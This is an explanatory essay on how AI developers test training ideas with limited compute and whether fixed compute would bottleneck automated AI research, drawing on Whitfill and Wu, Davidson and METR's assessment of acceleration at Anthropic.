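Developers can use fewer large runs per idea by testing several ideas in one run. This works best for ideas that have already passed a smaller test. If each idea has a 25% chance of being harmful, as in the example, a bundle of ten has only a 6% chance of being free of harmful ideas. If small tests have reduced the chance for each idea to 2%, that figure rises to 82%. If the bundle does contain a single harmful idea, the developer can find it in at most four more runs by repeatedly splitting the bundle in half. At the 2% rate, the whole process takes fewer than two runs on average, compared with ten for separate tests.

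However, a bundle of changes can beat the old recipe even if one of them is harmful, because the good changes outweigh it. The developer may notice that the total gain is smaller than expected, but overlapping gains can cause the same shortfall. Hugging Face therefore recommends changing one thing at a time, then combining the successful changes and testing again.

That discipline helped the SmolLM3 team find a bug during training. The model's loss looked normal, but at about 1 trillion tokens its benchmark scores were worse than those of a smaller predecessor at the same stage. The team had already tested every change to the architecture and the data, so it suspected the code that split the model across two processors. This code gave both processors the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with correlated parameters. The team fixed the bug within a day of noticing the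 gap in scores. It hadn't noticed the bug in earlier tests on the 3-billion-parameter model, which used the same code, because comparing two recipes can't reveal a fault that both share.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports tests of datasets both individually and in combination. To judge a new dataset, the team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The team then tested whole candidate mixes for the 100-billion-token stage that follows pretraining.

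To set the proportions of the pretraining data, the Olmo team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and used regression to estimate how each ingredient affected each task. Training on many mixes makes it possible to separate the effects of ingredients that vary together, provided that those effects are simple enough for the regression. The team's rule of thumb was five runs per ingredient, so 24 topics would take 120 runs. At 3 billion tokens each, these runs would use about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP in total, or 1/18,000 of the compute needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. When the team tried the mix of web text chosen this way on a model with 1 billion parameters, average performance improved, although 13 of 54 tasks got worse.

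### Spending compute in stages

A developer can start with very small tests of every idea and give more compute to the ones that do well. The simplest such method is successive halving, which divides the compute budget equally between rounds, trains all the remaining candidates for the same time in each round, and then drops the worse half. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied this method to choosing training settings. On several problems, successive halving reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the comparison methods.

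A common variant keeps the best third of the candidates after each round. Starting with 81 candidates, the developer gives each one 1/81 of a full run, then gives the best 27 1/27 of a full run each, and so on until one candidate gets a full run. Each of the five rounds uses as much compute as one full run, so the search uses the compute of five full runs instead of 81.

All such methods assume that rankings with little compute resemble rankings with much more. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that an early ranking is certain to hold only once each candidate's current loss differs from its final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If two candidates will end at 2.30 and 2.32, each has to be within 0.01 of its final loss, by which time most of the compute has been used. Early rankings are often right long before that, but they aren't guaranteed to be. A developer who doesn't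 know how fast the losses converge can't prove from partial runs whether a candidate is the best.

Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, shows that early rankings can be very misleading. The study tested twelve small language-model recipes for 5 minutes, then progressively fewer for 10 minutes, an hour and 12 hours. The recipe that won at 12 hours had ranked ninth on average after 5 minutes, and the runner-up tenth, so successive halving would have dropped both in the first round. They stayed in the study because Chavarro Polania had decided in advance to keep them as reference points. The leader after 10 minutes finished last of the three recipes tested for 12 hours.

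That reversal is understandable because the winner was the largest of the three models, and a large model gets through less text in a few minutes, so it starts slowly. A researcher who knew this could have allowed for it. The random seeds also changed between stages, which may account for some of the reordering. Running only three recipes for 12 hours used 144 GPU-hours, while running all nine that had reached the repeated 10-minute test would have used 432. But nobody ran the other six for 12 hours, so one of them might have won.

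The ranking of settings on a small model can closely match the ranking on a large one and still be wrong about important settings. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five groups of settings on models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.90, meaning only one neighbouring pair changed places. Yet high learning rates that worked well on the small model could make the large one overfit, so a developer who relied on the overall correlation might pick one of those rates.

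Multi-fidelity optimization generalises successive halving by letting an algorithm choose, after each result, both the next candidate and the resources to use in testing it. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a small test by the resources it uses and by R², here the squared correlation between its results and those of the full test. Suppose the available resources cover ten perfect tests or 100 small tests that each use a tenth as much. The selection formula from the previous section puts the best of ten ideas 1.54 standard deviations above average and the best of 100 at 2.51. The small tests therefore find a better idea if their correlation with the perfect one exceeds 1.54/2.51, or 0.61, which is an R² of 0.38. *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* (2026) warns that if the correlation is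 much lower, the whole search can use more resources than running full tests alone.

Developers can guard against misleading early results by giving some candidates a long run regardless of how they do at first. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) does this by running several versions of successive halving side by side. If a full run is 81 times as long as the shortest test, one version starts with 81 candidates and eliminates most of them early, while another gives five randomly chosen candidates a full run each. On a range of problems, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives. But this protection is only practical when full runs are affordable, and it would make no sense for a frontier developer to give five randomly chosen ideas a full run each.

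Judgment can guide the stages without determining the result alone. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (Hennig, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users guess each candidate's final performance and state how certain they are. The method combines each guess with a forecast from the partial training curve, and stops the search once the evidence is strong enough. Good guesses cut the budget by up to 80%, and misleading ones did no worse than having no guesses. The guarantee behind this result assumes that forecasts from partial curves become accurate as training continues. The experiments varied training length but not model size, so they don't show that the same protection against misleading guesses would hold when going from small models to large ones.

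### Learning from the final run

A developer who skips the validation run can still find out whether the idea works, because the final run also tests it, and the result can inform the next model. Suppose the developer in the worked example plans two models, and the idea would have the same effect on both. Testing first is worth 14 over the two models, after subtracting 10 for the test. Adopting the idea untested is worth 1 in the first model. If the result reveals what the idea did, the developer can then keep it if it helped and drop it if it didn't, which adds 12 for the second model. The total is 13, almost as much as testing first.

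An idea that isn't worth the risk for one model can also be worth trying if the developer expects to train a second. If the benefit were 20 instead of 30, untested adoption would lose 3 on average and the test would lose 2, so a developer with only one model to train should reject the idea. Over two models, untested adoption would gain 5 on average and the test would gain 6.

This depends on the developer being able to tell what the idea did. Without a second final run that leaves the idea out, the developer has to compare the result with a forecast. Even Marin's very accurate Delphi forecast had an error equivalent to about 8% of the compute, enough to hide many useful gains. And if the final model contains twenty untested ideas, the developer can't tell from its loss which of them helped. In the worked example, if the developer can recognise only a disaster and otherwise keeps the idea,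 untested adoption is worth 7 instead of 13 over two models.

Final runs also expose faults that tests of ideas miss. When the SmolLM3 run began, its speed dropped sharply, which had not happened in any earlier test. The team first suspected the hardware, but the same slowdown appeared on each machine it tested alone, and it shrank when the team reduced the planned number of steps. One cause was that the data loader built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the short tests had planned too few for this to matter.

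A final run can reduce the compute needed for later tests. At around 7 trillion tokens, Hugging Face took a saved copy of SmolLM3 and continued training it on new data mixes for 50 billion tokens each. Each test used the full-size model but only about 0.5% as much compute as the main run. This method suits decisions about data for the later stages of training, but it can't show how a different architecture would have performed from the start.

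The lessons from a final run are also more valuable when the developer can use them soon. Hugging Face advises small teams to train a new model every two or three months, because teams that train more often learn faster. A developer that trains one very large model a year has to wait much longer to correct a mistake, so it has more reason to do a validation run first.

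## What follows for AI progress on a fixed amount of compute

A company that can't buy more hardware has a fixed number of large runs to share among its researchers. If AI systems took over its research, it would soon have far more researchers but no more compute for experiments. How much faster progress would become, and for how long, depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists would measure as the elasticity of substitution between the two.

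### Researchers and compute as inputs

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 2, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about 20% more compute per researcher and spend a larger share of its budget on compute. If σ is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, and compute's share of the budget will fall.

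σ also determines what happens when only one input grows. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding researchers can raise research output without limit even with compute fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and output has a limit no matter how many researchers are added. If σ is exactly 1, output has no limit, but doubling the number of researchers always less than doubles output.

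Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a model of algorithmic progress around σ. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K_res, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. F is research effort, which combines research compute (K_res) and cognitive labour (L) with an elasticity of σ. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so constant effort yields ever smaller percentage improvements. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

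Once AI systems can do everything a human researcher does, labour becomes

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and those researchers then improve A further. Progress keeps accelerating if A ends up with a total exponent above 1 in the equation for dA/dt.

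If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if φ + λ > 1. If σ is exactly 1, the condition for acceleration is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling, and the condition is φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because with φ above 1 even a constant number of human researchers would have produced runaway progress.

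With made-up values of φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, the three sums are 1.2, 0.72 and 0.4, so progress accelerates only if researchers and compute are substitutes.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent software-only acceleration.

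They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x·K_res/K_tra

K_tra is the compute used for training models, and x is the extrapolation factor from the first section. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run are informative enough, x is 1,000. As training runs grew, each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but on this measure the companies did not respond by using more staff and fewer experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

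So data from the same companies and years lead to opposite answers, depending on what counts as the second input. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in other ways and leave open which version is right. One argument favours the second version, because if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

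| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that separates substitutes from complements. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be above 1.

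The data are rough. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. Their weakest assumption is that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, a ratio they took from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Denain and Wu's later estimates for three companies imply that research compute was three to nine times training compute, which is a very different ratio. Part of the gap may come from what each source counts as training. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the regression's results if it had stayed constant, because the regression fits a separate level for each company. But nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

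The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. Training compute enters that regression twice, once as a control and once, divided by three, as research compute. The two cancel out, so the estimate only measures whether headcount changed with the relative price of labour when training compute is held constant. It contains no separate information about how many experiments anyone ran.

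The second version also doesn't easily explain hiring at AI companies. If x and the ratio of research to training compute were both constant, the number of near-frontier experiments per company did not change in a decade. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their headcount each year from 2022 to 2024. If additional researchers were useless without more such experiments, these companies had no reason to hire them. Perhaps research compute grew faster than training compute, researchers could partly replace experiments, or x rose as the companies learned to get more from smaller runs.

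### When extrapolation improves with the algorithms

Whitfill and Wu point out that the value of x does not matter to their conditions as long as it is fixed. Increasing x from 15 to 100, as in the first section's example, would raise the ceiling on research effort but not remove it, and with φ below 1, progress would still slow once effort reached that ceiling.

Their model can be extended to cover a case they do not work out, in which x keeps rising. Suppose better AI systems are also better at predicting large runs from small ones, so that x grows in proportion to A^δ. If δ is 0, better algorithms do not improve extrapolation. If δ is 1, a tenfold improvement in algorithms means that an experiment can be a tenth of the size and still be as informative.

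With hardware fixed and its division between research and training unchanged, E then grows as A^δ, while labour grows as A. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input determines research effort, so effort grows as A to the power of δ or 1, whichever is smaller. The equation for progress becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(φ + λ·min(δ, 1))

and progress accelerates if φ + λ·min(δ, 1) > 1, for as long as x can keep rising. The extension changes the other two conditions as well.

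| | x fixed | x growing as A^δ |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | φ + λ·min(δ, 1) > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | φ + λ(1 − γ + γδ) > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ·max(δ, 1) > 1 |

If δ is 1 or more, the condition for progress to accelerate is the same for complements as for substitutes with a fixed x. The compute bottleneck then no longer determines whether progress accelerates, even if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right.

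The required δ depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, r is λ/(1 − φ), so for complements the new condition is δ > 1/r, and r has to exceed 1. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4, with great uncertainty, before accounting for fixed hardware. A tenfold improvement in algorithms has to raise x by a factor of about 1.8 if r = 4, and by a factor of 5.6 if r = 1.33, which the made-up values above imply.

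Progress speeds up only temporarily, because x cannot rise forever. Suppose researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, δ is 1, and x climbs from 15 to a limit of 1,000. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the percentage rate of progress is 2.3 times its starting value when x reaches the limit, and it returns to its starting value once the algorithms have improved by another factor of four. With φ = 0.8, so that r is 4, the peak is 12 times the starting rate, and progress stays above the starting rate until the algorithms have improved by a further factor of 300,000. Depending on φ, the same limit on x can therefore end the acceleration almost at once or hardly matter in practice.

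### What limits the extrapolation factor

Random noise only weakly limits x. Shrinking experiments from a hundredth of frontier size to a ten-thousandth doubles the forecast error caused by noise in the measured slope. Running four times as many experiments cancels that increase, and since each uses a hundredth of the compute, the decision still takes only 1/25 as much compute. More AI researchers could also tune each small run properly.

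If the trend changes between small runs and the frontier, more small runs do not help, because they only measure the wrong trend more precisely. An idea that shows no sign of working below a fiftieth of frontier compute has an x of at most 50, however good the researcher's judgment is. Other ideas, such as the Transformer, allow a much larger x.

So x differs from idea to idea, and researchers will first use up the ideas that take little compute to test. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes pretraining as hard for AI agents to improve, arguably because it takes a lot of compute to find out whether a change will work at scale. Agents may do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, since they can try many variations with little compute.

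Such uneven progress can stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, only one of which AI can improve. If both start out requiring the same amount of compute, even infinite progress on one only doubles overall efficiency. AI research could advance quickly on everything that small runs can settle and then be held back by the rest.

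Experiments also take time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that each step of a training run has to wait for the one before. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other new technology to shorten each one. A higher x helps here too, since smaller runs usually finish sooner. But AI researchers must still avoid duplicating each other's plans and must learn from each other's results, and only a limited number can usefully do so at any one time. Whitfill and Wu's λ includes a penalty for crowding but no such limit. Trammell thinks progress may come to depend on how quickly technology for coordinating researchers improves.

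### Davidson's replies to the bottleneck objection

Davidson answered the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists who make the objection often use a parameter ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ and is negative for complements. If researchers and compute start with equal weight and only the number of researchers grows, the pace of progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present value. In Davidson's example, ρ = −0.2, which caps progress at about 30 times its present pace, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers.

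The table shows how quickly progress approaches the cap under the same formula.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no cap |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI had used −0.4, an estimate for American manufacturing, to argue that any software-only acceleration would soon fade. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap speed at roughly 2 to 100 times, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

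Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might be able to reorganise in days or weeks, compared with the years a factory might need.

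Economists' estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them more skilled. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally skilled, so their model can represent better research judgment only as a higher x. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. The sample is small, and the effect is hard to guess.

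Another reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms do not change the number of these, because the frontier run benefits just as much. Both claims can be true, depending on what a company is trying to build. If it keeps aiming for the strongest model its chips can train, it gains no extra near-frontier experiments. But if it spends a while reproducing its present model with less and less compute, each efficiency gain allows more experiments at the scale that matters to it. In the extended model, this has the same effect as δ = 1.

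Davidson also argues that over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it has two weaknesses. First, a company's progress depends on its own experiments and what it learns from others, and we can't tell from a worldwide count how many experiments the leading companies ran. Second, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress was the Transformer's growing lead over older designs, which would have kept growing even without any experiments.

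Finally, Davidson thinks the caps are implausibly low, because abundant cognitive labour could design better experiments, stop them early, optimise every part of the system, and look for methods that need little compute. AI progress may also need only one of several routes to stay open, in which case the most favourable route would set the pace. In principle, AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can fully replace compute in the limit, though nobody would do research that way.

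Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would do little to slow the early stages. The table supports this up to a point. The results for those two values differ little with ten times the labour, but threefold with a thousand times. Davidson tentatively puts the probability at 10–40% that, without new hardware, algorithms improve enough in under a year to be worth 100,000 times more training compute.

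Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on either side of Davidson's range. Their estimate of 0.89 for raw compute corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a cap of over 300. That cap would hardly constrain anyone for a long time. Their estimate for near-frontier experiments implies no acceleration from labour alone. In that version, the cap is also proportional to x, so a sevenfold improvement in extrapolation would raise a cap of 32 to more than 200.

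### Would fixed compute slow discovery?

The estimates of r come from years in which compute was growing rapidly. If many important gains grow with scale, some of the progress in those years came from larger runs and would stop once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In the earlier example, where an idea's benefit rises 2.5-fold with each hundredfold increase in compute, that growth alone makes the idea about 35% more valuable each year, an increase that would disappear if compute were fixed.

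Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. These figures rest on an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its estimated size. Almost all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to the Transformer.

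The straightforward conclusion is that progress on fixed hardware would be slower than past rates suggest. Eth and Davidson partly agree. Researchers may have picked the easiest improvements at each new scale as computers grew, and fixed hardware would offer no new scales. Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, partly because large experiments would be scarcer.

An r below 1 would still allow a period of fast progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, though progress would slow throughout.

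But the same evidence also makes past progress a worse guide to future progress. If each scale has its own set of useful algorithms, the set available at a future frontier could be much richer or much poorer than the one available at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought's notes describe a scenario in which compute first grows to 10^32 FLOP and automated research takes off there. The researchers might then find many algorithms that were out of reach at 10^27, so an acceleration that starts later, on more hardware, could go further.

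Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If real algorithms behave like this, automated researchers will soon have ideas that need more compute than they have. Further progress would then depend on how far today's algorithms are from making full use of today's compute, which historical growth rates do not reveal.

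They also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected to do large runs. A company whose compute is growing fourfold a year has little reason to look for ideas that work best at its current scale. If its compute stopped growing, it would look for different ideas, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Progress could then continue on fixed compute, but it would depend on this new search, and there is little past evidence of what the search would find.

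### A frontier that stops moving

Fixed hardware would help researchers predict large runs from smaller experiments, because the gap in size between the two would stop growing. If frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, an experiment that is a hundredth of frontier size today will be 1/450 next year and about 1/2,000 the year after, so researchers running experiments of the same size have to extrapolate further each year. With fixed hardware, the largest run a company can make would stay roughly the same size.

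Results near the frontier would also keep their value. Today, a company's large validation runs become medium-sized by comparison as its models grow. On fixed hardware, a company that makes ten large runs a year would have thirty results after three years, all at about the scale it still cares about, each with the small runs that preceded it. Since judges predict experiments much better when they have records from the same setting, x should be easier to raise than it is today.

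The advantage has limits. Instabilities that depend on a model's width or training length would appear at the same widths and lengths as before, but better algorithms would take models to losses and abilities that nobody had seen. Behaviour that depends on ability, such as how a model responds to reinforcement learning, could therefore still surprise researchers. New architectures might also scale differently from those in the records.

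*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a more pessimistic argument. It interprets the limited data as suggesting that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but says it is unclear whether they do. With hardware fixed, frontier runs stop growing in FLOP, so the argument applies only if experiments need more compute as frontier models become more capable, even when the compute used to train them stays the same.

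### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require specifying how labour and compute combine. The product of three quantities has to exceed 1: how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort, how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

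They use a value of 1 for the first, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute or algorithmic efficiency. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to sustain acceleration.

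They put the actual figure at roughly 9%, based on comparing a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive with a rise of 16 points since February 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is increasing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), where two of the paper's economists work, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The two discuss several bottlenecks, do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

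The 15% threshold depends on progress continuing at its past rate when compute does not grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach's team that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Replacing their threefold growth with 1.5-fold growth lowers the first quantity from 1 to 0.37 and raises the threshold from 15% to about 42%. The true threshold for a frontier company with fixed compute could be anywhere between these two values, or outside that range if researchers redirected their search.

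The 9% figure has a similar weakness. We can't infer how much faster algorithms improve from a report that engineers are four times as productive, because engineers may still have to wait for experiments. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, each further point of capability will add less than the last unless some of it goes into raising x.

Some evidence suggests that returns diminish even when experiments are small. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but returns then fell much faster than they do for spending on human labour, and progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This plateau probably reflects the agents' limited judgment as much as a shortage of compute, so better models might avoid it.

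### Experiments that would measure these quantities

The most direct way to estimate σ is to vary the inputs deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials for the same purpose. Because human teams are expensive, a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

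A short trial could make compute look like a tighter bottleneck than it is, since teams would have little time to reorganise around their new mix of inputs. A trial with small models could understate the bottleneck, because it would leave out the near-frontier experiments in dispute. The manager survey covers the right scale, but it records only opinions.

The companies already have some of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on experimental compute over time and by area of research, which would replace the assumed ratio of 1 to 3. They also ask for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would separate gains that grow with compute from those that don't.

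Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT faster, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

None of these designs would measure δ, but a company with a scaling ladder could. It would give successive generations of its AI models the test of judgment across scales described earlier, in which judges see only the small runs, and find the smallest runs from which each generation still makes the right decision, say, nine times out of ten. Those runs give that generation's x. If x rose from 15 to 60 while algorithms became ten times as efficient, δ would be about 0.6, enough to sustain acceleration only if r is above 1.7. The company would have to keep the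 large results out of the models' training data. It would also need enough ideas that had failed at scale, since a judge that approves everything looks accurate when most of the ideas succeeded.

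## What the recent acceleration inside AI companies shows

No company has published a test like that. But during 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released unusually detailed records of how fast their models were improving, and both show an acceleration. This alone doesn't mean researchers have learned to do without large runs, because a company can also speed up when its engineers write code faster, when it has more compute, or when a large run finally works after several failures. Researchers are replacing large runs only if each run yields more improvement than before or the company needs fewer of them.

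### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

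METR's public estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how much this figure depends on the analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that an earlier estimate, made with fewer unreleased models, was about 1.7. The blogger dprkay fitted the same scores with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a steeper slope (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

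| Basis of the estimate | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Fewer unreleased models included | about 1.7 |
| Single jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |

METR concludes that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. According to dprkay, of the eleven researchers METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest.

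Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to large runs, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed the estimates of algorithmic progress and, by METR's account, most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

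The information that remains public reveals little about how Anthropic tests ideas. Training compute differs from compute for experiments, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its chips. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. METR also did not publish separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, it would not show whether Anthropic still needs large runs to test a new pretraining method.

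METR reports that the company's AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers saw "signs of life". This finding suggests that AI has not taken over the hardest decisions and has so far helped mainly by making human researchers faster.

### How much faster coding is worth

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output under every economic model used, assuming that each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

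O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that a team can now write and debug its experiments in hours instead of days, but still needs as much cluster time as ever to find out whether the ideas work. If so, a large increase in labour should produce a much smaller increase in progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large the increase in labour must have been. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms. If total progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast: three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms used to contribute twice as much. Allowing for uncertainty about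 how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. On those assumptions, multiplying algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 with no extra compute requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

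If these figures are right, compute is already a substantial constraint at Anthropic, since ten times the labour has only doubled the pace. But the closeness of the two estimates, ten and twelve, is weak evidence. Cotra assumed how strong the constraint was, and Cunningham and colleagues thought that an earlier estimate by Anthropic's engineers of a fourfold productivity gain was very likely too high.

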